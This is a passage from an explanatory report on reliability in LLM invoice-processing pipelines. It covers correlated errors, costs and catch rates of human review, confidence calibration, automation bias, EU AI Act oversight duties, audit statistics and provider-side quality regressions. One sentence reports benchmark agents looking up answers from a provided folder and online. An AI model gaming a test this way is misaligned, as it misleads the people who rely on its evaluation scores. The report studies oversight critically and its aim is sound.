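Code that compares exact amounts should fail far less often than that. Comparing free text is harder. The system by Patel and colleagues groups answers by numerical similarity, so that "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as the same answer. A measure that tolerant might also group €4,150 with €4,750, since they differ by a single digit. The system then asks one model to choose the best answer in the winning group, so that model alone would decide between the two amounts.

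### Why correlation hurts a backup but helps a chain

Shared errors make voters and other backups less valuable, but they raise the success rate of a chain in which every step must succeed. If two model steps are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.25% of cases and both are right in 90.25%. If half of each step's errors instead come from a shared cause, both are wrong in 2.56% of cases and both are right in 92.56%.

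Both figures rise by the same 2.31 percentage points. Each step's own error rate stays at 5%, so whenever two errors that would have hit separate invoices fall on the same one, there is one more invoice with two errors and one more with none. Statisticians call the increase the covariance of the errors. With error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$,

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e_1 e_2 + \text{Cov}$$

$$P(\text{both right}) = (1-e_1)(1-e_2) + \text{Cov}$$

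The 6,000 tasks that Bhardwaj and colleagues gave to two copies of one model show the same thing on a larger scale:

| Outcome | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both failed | 14.6% | 36.3% |
| Both succeeded | 38.1% | 59.7% |

If the second copy were a backup, so that a task failed only when both copies did, multiplying the failure rates would understate the risk by more than half. If both copies had to succeed, multiplying the success rates would give 38.1%, but the true figure was 59.7%. The formula $p^n$ is therefore too pessimistic for a chain whose errors are positively correlated. Correlation can raise the chain's success rate only as far as that of its least reliable step, so two steps that are each right 95% of the time can both be right in at most 95% of cases.

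The invoice pipeline can contain both arrangements. A smudge that causes errors in several steps of the chain spoils only one invoice, but if it causes the same misreading in both the extraction step and the second reading meant to catch extraction mistakes, the wrong amount goes through and appears confirmed. A firm that uses one model for everything, including the checks, may therefore have more error-free invoices than $p^n$ predicts, but its checks may catch fewer of the remaining errors.

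## Where people should check outputs

Errors that several models share need a different kind of check, which in most firms means having an employee open the scan. People are slower and more expensive than software, so a firm has to decide which cases to escalate from the automated path to a person.

### What a review costs and saves

Reviewing a case pays if

$$e \times c \times L > k$$

Here $e$ is the probability that the output is wrong, $L$ is the cost of an uncaught error, and $k$ is the cost of one review. The catch rate, $c$, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer notices and corrects. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this kind of rule to Chow, who in 1970 weighed the cost of errors against the cost of rejections to work out when a classifier should decline to answer.

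Suppose an American firm runs a similar pipeline on 10,000 invoices a month. The pipeline gets 0.5% of them wrong, a missed error costs $200 on average, and reviewing an invoice costs $3 of a clerk's time. Checking every invoice would lose money, because even a perfect reviewer would prevent only $1 in losses per invoice on average, and one who catches 70% of errors would prevent 70 cents.

Now suppose software can flag the 10% of invoices that contain 80% of the errors. The 1,000 flagged invoices would contain 40 of the month's 50 errors, an error rate of 4%. Each $3 review by the same reviewer would then save, on average, 0.04 × 0.70 × $200 = $5.60. Reviewing one of the other 9,000 invoices would save about 16 cents.

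| Policy | Cost of reviews | Errors left | Cost of errors left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | $0 | 50 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Review everything | $30,000 | 15 | $3,000 | $33,000 |
| Review flagged invoices | $3,000 | 22 | $4,400 | $7,400 |

Solving the rule for $e$ gives a break-even error rate of $k/(cL)$, or 2.1% here. This rate depends heavily on what an error would cost. If a mistake on a large invoice would cost $20,000, the break-even rate drops to 0.02%, and the firm should review every invoice of that size, flagged or not.

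The rule leaves out the harm reviewers do when they change correct outputs. If the reviewer wrongly changed 1% of the correct outputs among the flagged invoices, and each such change also cost $200, the saving would fall from $5.60 to $3.68 per review. At 2%, the reviews would lose money.

### Five candidate places

| Where or when to check | Why a review pays there | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
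| After extraction | The reviewer compares one figure with the scan | Errors that later steps add |
| On low confidence | Few reviews, if confidence tracks correctness | Confident errors |
| On disagreement between models | Many of the flagged cases are wrong | Errors the models share |
| Before an irreversible action | Last chance to avoid the full loss | Errors that a summary hides |
| At the end | The reviewer sees the whole result | Errors that need the source to detect |

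A firm can have people check outputs both just after extraction and just before payment. Reviewers will probably catch the largest share of errors just after extraction, because errors become harder to recognise with each later step. The check before payment matters because an error costs much more once the firm has paid.

The firm that misread €4,150 as €4,750 already has an employee approve each payment, but shows them only a model's note. If 4% of flagged invoices contain errors, a reviewer must catch at least 37.5% of those errors to justify a $3 review, and someone who sees only the note may not catch that many. If the firm showed the cropped scan next to the amount, the employee could check both the extraction and the payment in one review.

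A check at the end of the pipeline works well for a written report, where a reader may notice that two chapters contradict each other, but badly for payments, because the money has already been sent. Reviewing a random sample of finished cases can still help estimate error rates, though it isn't meant to stop individual errors.

Disagreement between models can be a very efficient way to choose which outputs people review. Suppose a second model also reads every invoice, is wrong on 0.5% of them too, and shares half its errors with the first. The two readings then differ on about 50 of the 10,000 invoices, and the first model is wrong on about 25 of those. Reviewing all 50 costs $150 and, at a 70% catch rate, saves $3,500. Even if the second reading cost a cent per invoice, or $100, few other checks would return as much. This method misses the first model's other 25 errors because the second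 model makes the same ones.

### Confidence that tracks correctness

Selective prediction means accepting a model's answer only when its confidence is above a threshold and escalating the rest. Confidence can come from the probabilities the model gives its tokens, from a second call that asks it to check its answer, or from simply asking it to state a percentage. If the pipeline accepts a share $s$ of cases, of which a share $a$ is right, and reviewers get a share $h$ of the others right, the share of right results overall is

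$$R = s\,a + (1-s)\,h$$

Raising the threshold lowers $s$ and sends more work to people. It raises $a$ only if the outputs newly sent to people are wrong more often than the ones the pipeline keeps.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Scale AI researchers, measured how well this works for 16 recent systems. Each system answered 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated its confidence as a percentage. The researchers used half the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each system and the other half to test it.

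GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. People had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's to show with statistical confidence that at least 76% of results would be right. Sonnet 5 required less review because its confidence values better separated right answers from wrong ones. Across the 16 systems, accuracy was essentially unrelated to how well confidence values separated right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and the only threshold that met the selection rule sent every case to a person.

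These review rates depend on the assumption that people get 90% of escalated cases right, which nobody measured. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge this and calculate that human accuracy could fall to 68% with Sonnet 5 and 81% with GPT-5.4 before each system missed the target. The formula also implies that about 16% of the answers accepted from Sonnet 5 without review were wrong. An accounts department could not tolerate that error rate, though clinical questions of this kind are much harder than reading an amount.

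A standard measure of such a signal is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The 16 systems scored between 0.56 and 0.71. The flag in the invoice example, which found 80% of errors in 10% of cases, would score 0.85 as a yes-or-no signal.

That gap matters for the cost rule. If the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a signal of 0.71 puts only about 31% of the errors in the least confident tenth of invoices. Those invoices would have an error rate of 1.5%, and each $3 review would save about $2.15. Choosing invoices for review by stated confidence of that quality would therefore cost the firm more than it saved. The firm would do better with flags such as a mismatch with the purchase order, disagreement between readings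 or a third retry.

A signal can also rank answers well and still give misleading percentages, as *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found for several open models. Confidence is calibrated if answers given at 90% are right 90% of the time. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a small model trained to forecast events was right 70% of the time when it stated 93% confidence, and 44% of the time when it stated 75%. A firm that used those percentages directly in the cost rule would review far too few cases.

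ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. They used the Brier score, the average of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% scores 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that.

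Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best calibration scores, both 0.103, about level with the one human volunteer's 0.105. The five poor scores are the better evidence that accuracy and calibration can diverge. ffrench-Constant and colleagues instead stress that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but those two models' scores are equal to three decimal places. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367. It is one of the newer models, and the kind of small, cheap model a firm might choose for routine extraction.

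Asking a model to check its own answers helps more on some tasks than others. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared ways of choosing which 80% of a small Qwen model's answers to accept. On science questions, selecting by self-check gave an error rate of 27.1% among accepted answers, compared with 36.9% when selecting by the average probability of the answer's tokens. On questions about common misconceptions, the gap was smaller (39.5% compared with 44.4%), and a different probability score did better than both.

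Firms can correct for poor calibration with their own data. They take a few hundred or thousand cases with known answers, measure the error rate among cases scoring above each threshold, and pick the threshold that accepts the most cases while keeping the error rate acceptable. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) adds a margin for chance by using the upper end of a confidence interval instead of the measured rate. In the clinical test, 95% of the thresholds chosen with this margin kept the error rate acceptable on new cases, compared with only 46% of those chosen without it. Firms have to repeat this process when the model or the mix of invoices changes, and no threshold will work well if the signal ranks cases badly.

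### How well reviewers catch errors

The catch rate of 70% is also an assumption, and experiments suggest that it is often too high. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. People may overlook a problem because the system did not point it out, or follow wrong advice, as when the approver accepts an unjustified surcharge.

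Training does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free recommendations, and the difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Since three of the cases had sound recommendations in both groups, the loss on the flawed ones was probably about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants chose to use the recommendations.

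Experience protects reviewers more against wrong suggestions, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. All of them could see the image, so access to the source does not guarantee that a reviewer will use it independently.

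People without special expertise did about as badly on reasoning puzzles. In three experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School, 1,372 participants could consult an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Participants overruled 19.7% of its wrong answers, according to *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. They accepted 93% of its correct answers, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*, so they were only somewhat more suspicious of wrong answers than of right ones.

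Other research is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task, while the studies in which experts did realistic work found weak evidence of bias or none. A real-world trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who received a chatbot's assessment and those of doctors who did not. This is evidence that the doctors did not copy the assessments wholesale, but it does not show how often they would catch a wrong one. Like the experts, a clerk approving invoices does work with real consequences, but the clerk's task is more repetitive and the clerk probably has less interest in each case.

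People miss more errors when checking is repetitive and errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images miss more targets when targets are rare, and errors are rare in a good pipeline. The closest evidence for language models comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approved 97% of its requests for permission to run a command. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not prove that users were careless.

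Anthropic tested whether people were reading the prompts by having 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, once in each session, replacing the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If clerks caught errors at those rates, each $3 review of a flagged invoice would save $1.36 early in a session and $0.40 later on.

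Anthropic used the study to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, and comparing an amount with a scan is easier than judging a command. Still, the setting alone doesn't easily explain the fall during the session. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. Approving a plan is a larger and less frequent decision, and a plan may contain more to dislike, but the contrast suggests that people engage when a request seems to need their judgement.

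Supervising several systems at once is tiring. Julie Bedard of Boston Consulting Group and colleagues surveyed 1,488 full-time workers in the United States. Rogelberg (2026), in *'AI brain fry' is real*, reports that people whose AI work needed close oversight described 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Self-reported productivity rose with up to three AI tools and fell with four or more. Of those who used AI, 14% had experienced this kind of fatigue, which was most common among people who used multiple tools or oversaw multiple agents (Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026)). A survey can't establish the cause, since people with demanding jobs may both supervise more AI and be more tired, but it gives a firm reason to doubt that one clerk can watch four pipelines as well as a single pipeline.

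### Raising the catch rate

The easiest improvement is to show reviewers the source, provided they can check it quickly. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone, and can otherwise increase it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more as checking gets harder. The approver can compare a cropped scan in seconds but has no quick way to check the model's explanatory note.

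The reviewer can also answer before seeing the model's answer. For an invoice, the clerk would type the amount from the scan into an empty field, and code would compare it with the figure the model extracted. The model's figure then can't influence the clerk's reading. This takes longer for a judgement, such as whether a surcharge is justified.

This is one of the measures that reduce over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*, but it does not eliminate the problem. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in an image, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. They abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%, and corrected a wrong judgement in 29. The 7% understates the risk from wrong advice, because the 560 include assessments in which the advice was right. Time pressure did not make the experts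 abandon correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

People can answer before seeing an AI's advice and still benefit from it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues studied 70 clinicians in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. According to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), diagnosis improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. However, clinicians working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone, so adding a person does not necessarily improve accuracy.

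A human check may reduce accuracy if the reviewer is weaker than the model. *The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026), a student essay, simulated firms that required employees to record their own judgement before consulting AI. Worst-case losses fell by 38% in one firm with skilled and varied staff, but by 22% in one with less skilled and more uniform staff, partly because the second firm's staff often made worse judgements than the AI. These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions and are not measurements, but the cost rule supports the same caution because it gives a poor reviewer no extra weight for being human.

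The decline in Anthropic's experiment is a reason to limit how many outputs a person checks at a time. The 1,000 flagged invoices come to about 50 per working day, which one clerk could check in several short sessions or two clerks could share. The experiment doesn't show whether a break restores attention, so the firm would have to test that. Bedard and colleagues found less fatigue where managers provided training and support.

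A business can estimate how many errors a reviewer catches by planting known ones. Suppose code adds 40 invoices with deliberately wrong amounts to the 1,000 flagged for review, then removes the planted invoices before payment. The extra reviews cost $120. If the clerk catches 28, the estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 82%. The clerk also meets an error in about one invoice in 13 instead of one in 25, which may help because errors are easier to miss when they are rare. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because a clerk who catches a misplaced decimal point may still miss a 7 that should be a 1.

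Immediate feedback on planted errors may also help people catch mistakes. In one of Shaw and Nave's experiments, half of the 450 participants received a small bonus for correct answers and learned immediately whether each answer was right. According to PsyPost, the rejection rate for faulty advice rose from 20% to 42%. Because the experiment combined the bonus with the feedback, it's unclear which of them helped, and participants who received both still failed to reject more than half of the faulty advice.

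### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

For some pipelines, human oversight will be a legal duty regardless of the cost rule. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. The article mentions automation bias as something they should stay aware of. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

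These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. These systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery, the date is 2 August 2028 (SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*). An invoice pipeline would not normally count as high-risk, but one that sorts job applicants by résumé, as ICE's tool did, generally would if an employer used it in the EU.

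Article 14 requires human oversight to be effective and proportionate to the risk, but it sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. This leaves room for a firm to document that it has a trained reviewer with a stop button without ever measuring how many errors that person finds.

### Reviewers who mainly absorb blame

Critics of human oversight say that a nominal reviewer often protects the organisation more than its customers. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure in an automated system over which they had little control. The approver in the invoice pipeline fits this description, because the log records the approval but not the missing scan. The Department of Veterans Affairs cited human review as the safeguard for its contract cancellations, though employees said they couldn't see who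 made the final decisions.

Firms might keep such reviewers even when their catch rate is near zero. Their reviews save almost nothing in errors, but the signature may still be worth more than $3 to a firm that can use it to shift responsibility. The cost rule doesn't include that benefit, which also gives the firm a reason not to measure the catch rate.

The objection to human approval is strongest when the approver could not realistically refuse. It is weaker when a clerk has the scan, a manageable number of cases and the authority to stop a payment. The firm can plant errors to test whether the clerk is finding any. If the catch rate stays near zero even under these conditions, the firm should remove the approval step, so that nobody downstream assumes a signed payment has been checked, and rely on controls that don't depend on attention, such as a payment cap.

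## Monitoring and reliability engineering in operation

A firm can plant errors to measure how many mistakes a clerk catches, but it has to monitor the running pipeline to track how many it makes. That number can change whenever a supplier redesigns its invoices or a model provider alters its servers.

### Why uptime and error logs miss wrong answers

Operators of ordinary software watch uptime (the share of time that a service responds) and error logs, which list crashes and rejected requests. Both work well when a failed request returns an error code, because a program can count those failures without knowing the right answers. For example, requests to several Claude models began to fail at 00:50 UTC on 22 September 2026. Anthropic posted a notice seven minutes later, and the problem ended by 02:10, according to its *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026).

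Monitoring that checks only whether the server responds records a success even when a request returns €4,750 instead of €4,150. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted in *Anthropic status* that a bug at Anthropic degraded some of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from 5 August to 4 September 2025. The servers responded throughout, so this kind of monitoring would have missed the bug.

Providers' public figures are also too coarse for monitoring a pipeline. OpenAI's availability figures combine all customers, models and types of error, as OpenAI explains in *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026). When OpenAI first reported that incident on 27 October, it didn't specify whether the model had become slower, less available or less accurate.

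### Traces and outside records

A trace is a linked record of everything that happened to one case. For an invoice, it would contain the scan, each step's input and output, the model version and instructions, the results of the checks, the number of tries and the name of the approver. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) would add the case's effects outside the system, how serious any failure was and what the firm did about it.

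Somebody has to discover by other means that the €4,750 figure is wrong. The trace then shows which step produced it, and the firm can list every other invoice from that supplier that the same model version read.

Traces also provide warning signs with little extra work. If the share of invoices that need a third try doubles overnight, something has changed. But errors can increase without triggering these signs, because a check that can't detect a certain error won't reject more invoices when that error becomes common.

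Because traces hold bank details and personal data, a firm has to limit who can read them, even though this makes errors harder to investigate. Anthropic wrote that its privacy rules hampered its investigation of the 2025 bugs by restricting engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic*). A firm can mask names and account numbers as long as it keeps enough of the record to reconstruct what happened.

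Reconciliation compares the pipeline's results with records kept by others. The supplier's monthly statement would list an invoice of €4,980 against a payment of €5,700. A smudge on the scan can't affect that statement, and the comparison covers every invoice from a supplier that sends one. If such suppliers send half the firm's invoices and 2% of the month's 10,000 are wrong, their statements would expose about 100 of the 200 errors, though perhaps a month late. Bank statements arrive sooner but would expose only the double payment, because a misread amount is still the amount the firm meant to pay.

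### What a clean audit shows

To estimate the error rate across all suppliers, the firm can draw finished invoices at random and compare each with its original. The sample has to include invoices that no check flagged, because a clerk who reviews only flagged cases learns very little about how often the rest are wrong.

If the true error rate is $e$, the probability that $n$ random invoices are all right is $(1-e)^n$. Setting this to 5% for 300 invoices gives

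$$(1-e)^{300} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad e = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} = 0.99\%$$

If a random sample of 300 invoices contains no errors, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce an error-free sample of that size less than 5% of the time. For $n$ error-free cases, the upper limit is about $3/n$, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

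An error rate of 1% would still mean 100 wrong invoices a month. The calculation also assumes that the auditor finds every error. If the auditor finds only 70%, the limit rises to about 1.4%. At 50 audits a week, auditing 300 invoices takes six weeks, so the result is an average over that period, and a sharp rise in errors in the sixth week would barely affect it.

### How long a rise goes unnoticed

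Suppose the pipeline normally gets 0.4% of invoices wrong, and a change one Monday raises this to 2%. With 50 audits a week, the chance of finding at least one error is

$$1 - 0.996^{50} = 18\% \quad\text{before, and}\quad 1 - 0.98^{50} = 64\% \quad\text{after}$$

An error in the sample is therefore 3.5 times as likely after the change as before. If the firm thought there was a 5% chance that something had gone wrong that week, finding an error should raise its estimate to only about 16%. A firm that raised an alarm at every error would have about nine false alarms a year.

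Waiting for two errors in the same week before raising an alarm nearly eliminates false alarms but delays the true one. The firm handles about 2,300 invoices a week, so at a 2% error rate it gets about 46 wrong each week.

| Audits per week | Errors that trigger the alarm | Weeks between false alarms | Chance of an alarm each week at 2% | Average weeks to the alarm | Wrong invoices by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
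| 50 | 1 | 5.5 | 64% | 1.6 | 73 |
| 50 | 2 | 58 | 26% | 3.8 | 175 |
| 100 | 3 | 129 | 32% | 3.1 | 143 |
| 200 | 4 | 112 | 57% | 1.8 | 81 |

With 50 audits and an alarm at two errors, the change would cause about 140 of the 175 wrong invoices. The alarm also has a 5% chance of taking more than about ten weeks, by which time the firm would have around 460 wrong invoices. Quadrupling the audits cuts the average wait by about half.

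Pan, Hong and Xie recommend sequential monitoring, which carries evidence over from week to week. One such method keeps a running score. Each audited invoice changes the score by the logarithm of how much more likely that result is at an error rate of 2% than at 0.4%. An error adds $\ln(0.02/0.004) = 1.61$, and a clean invoice subtracts 0.016, though the score never falls below zero. It takes about 100 clean invoices to cancel one error, so single errors in two neighbouring weeks count together. But at an error rate of 2%, a week's 50 audited invoices raise the score by only about 0.8 on average, so an alarm set at 3 will still usually take weeks to go off.

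Random audits take even longer to find a problem that affects only one supplier. Suppose a supplier that sends 40 invoices a month adopts a new layout, and the model misreads every one. A week's 50 audits have only an 18% chance of including any of that supplier's invoices, and by the time one is audited, the firm will on average have paid about 50 of them wrongly. It is better to have code detect new layouts and send the first few invoices to a clerk, who would find the problem the same day.

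### A target for correctness

Google popularised the error budget, the amount of failure a team will tolerate in its service, as part of site reliability engineering. If the team's target is to answer 99.9% of requests, its error budget is the remaining 0.1%. The team can release changes freely until failures use up the budget, and then it stops releasing and works on reliability.

The invoice firm could aim to pay the right amount on 99.5% of invoices, which leaves an error budget of 50 wrong invoices a month. At the usual error rate of 0.4%, it would use 40. At 2%, it would use up the budget in about eight days, well before the audit would raise an alarm on average.

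Software counts every uptime failure, so the team knows how much of that error budget remains, but the firm has to estimate how much of its correctness budget remains from audits. Fifty audits a week make about 217 a month. If one audited invoice is wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from 0.01% to 2.5%, or from one to about 250 wrong invoices in 10,000. The firm couldn't tell whether it had used almost none of its budget or five times the full amount.

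Proving that the target has been met is just as hard. Showing that the error rate is below 0.5% would take about 600 audits in a row without an error, and a pipeline with a true error rate of 0.4% would produce such a run only 9% of the time. A target is therefore useful for deciding in advance how to respond to bad results, but it shouldn't be used to certify a good month. For example, the firm might decide that it will stop changing prompts and send more invoices to people when the evidence turns bad.

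Counting invoices also gives an overpayment of €7 the same weight as one of €70,000. A second target, for the amount of money paid wrongly, would correct for this. The firm could audit every very large invoice so that the estimate of this amount doesn't depend on whether the sample includes one.

### Changes at the model provider

A pipeline can get worse without anyone in the firm changing it. The best-documented cases come from Anthropic, which published analyses of two periods when this happened.

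InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. A routing error affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, on 31 August. A misconfigured group of servers corrupted some output from Sonnet 4 and two Opus models for several days. A bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for a particular chip, disrupted the selection of the most likely tokens and affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The faults produced different symptoms on different hardware, so users' complaints didn't point to a single cause. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), engineers had identified the causes by 12 September, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared.

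Anthropic's own tests did not detect the damage, partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes", according to a passage Willison quotes. Claude can't recover this way in an invoice step that returns a single number, because the step has no later turn.

In spring 2026, three changes made Claude Code, the company's programming agent, worse. The dates come from Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*:

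| Change | Introduced | Undone |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April |
| An instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April |

The first was deliberate. Some users had complained of long waits, and the company's tests had shown only slightly worse results at medium effort.

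The second bug came from a change meant to save computing. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to discard the old reasoning once. Instead it did so at every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude had less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier actions. The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's staff. An unrelated internal experiment and a display change made the bug harder to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week.

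The third was an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. It passed several weeks of testing. Engineers then ran a broader set of tests, removing lines of the instructions one at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop.

Users noticed the problem first. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported complaints spreading on X, GitHub and Reddit a week before the company published its explanation. One user, Stella Laurenzo, had analysed 6,852 of the agent's session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had shifted from researching before it edited to editing straight away. InfoQ (2026) notes that Anthropic's account fits the reported symptoms but doesn't confirm all of Laurenzo's claims. The analysis was possible because Laurenzo had kept traces, which can show a change in how the model works before anyone has counted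 wrong results.

The company that wrote these accounts has an interest in showing that its mistakes were honest, and only it had access to the evidence. It was still unusually candid about which checks failed. None of the 2026 changes affected the interface that a pipeline's code normally uses to call a model, but they did affect Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit that firms use to build their own agents.

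Many providers let customers pin a pipeline to a dated version of a model, which prevents a silent switch to a newer one. Pinning would not have helped in 2025, when server faults caused the problems and the models had not changed. A pinned version also stops being available when the provider retires it.

### Tests on fixed cases and gradual release

Audits can take weeks to detect a change because errors have to turn up first. A regression test is faster. The firm keeps a fixed set of past invoices with verified amounts and, after every change, runs the pipeline on them with payments disabled. With 1,000 such invoices, a rise in the error rate from 0.4% to 2% would increase the expected number of errors from 4 to 20. An alarm set at ten errors would detect the rise more than 99% of the time and go off by mistake less than 1% of the time. The firm should also run the test about once a day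 when it has changed nothing, since the provider may have changed something.

The test covers only what is in the set and won't catch a new layout, so the firm should add to the set every kind of failure it finds in operation. The test also has to run on the same software as the live pipeline. Anthropic's staff missed the 2026 problems partly because many of them used a different build from the one customers had.

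Each test case also needs a clear pass mark. After the 2025 bugs, Mike Hearn, a commenter on Hacker News, pointed out that the code Anthropic published for the compiler bug only printed its results, so a program couldn't have used it to detect whether the bug had returned.

The reference answers used to test a pipeline have to be correct, and the model must not have access to them. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in their customer-service benchmark because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. In their second benchmark, the agents had access to a folder containing the correct answers, and some looked the answers up online. A test of an invoice pipeline could have the same flaw if a model step can search the accounts, where the verified amount is already recorded.

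Before switching to a new model or prompt, the firm can run it in the background on live invoices while the old version still makes the payments. If the old version gets 0.4% wrong and the new one 2%, they must disagree on at least 1.6% of invoices, or about 37 a week. A clerk who checks only the disagreements would see within days which version is usually right, and no supplier would be paid the wrong amount because of the trial. The trial requires a second set of model calls and can't reveal errors that both versions make, but those errors don't affect which version is better.

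If the comparison looks good, the new version can start with 5% of the invoices. At an error rate of 2%, it would get two or three invoices wrong a week, compared with 46 if it processed all of them. Anthropic has promised similar measures for changes that might make Claude less capable, including gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before it reaches everyone.

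### More accurate models are not equally more reliable

A new model usually comes with a higher accuracy score, which may tempt a firm to skip these steps. Rabanser and colleagues tested whether reliability rises along with accuracy. Besides the consistency measure described earlier, they used eleven others, in four groups:

| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of actions, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
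| Robustness | How much accuracy survives technical faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, separates successes from failures, and does both together |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm that does |

The evaluation used five rewordings of each instruction and, in the fault tests, made tools fail with a probability of 20%. The overall reliability score averages the first three groups and excludes safety, because an average would hide a rare catastrophe.

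Princeton's public *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows accuracy ranging from 16.7% to 80.0% across 15 models, and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate model scores 0.85 for reliability and the least accurate scores 0.69. Their scores for consistency alone are closer, at 0.77 and 0.72.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates how far reliability lags behind accuracy, because even weak models score above 0.8 for robustness, which leaves little room to improve. It is fairer to compare how far each model falls short of a perfect score, though reliability still improves more slowly by that measure. From the least to the most accurate model, the shortfall in accuracy shrinks to about a quarter of its size, and the shortfall in reliability to about half.

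Most of the tested models handled failing tools and changed data formats well, but several lost accuracy when only the wording of the instructions changed. A firm that edits a prompt for style should therefore rerun its regression test. In the customer-service tasks, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, though a language model judged what counted as a violation. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to solve a task.

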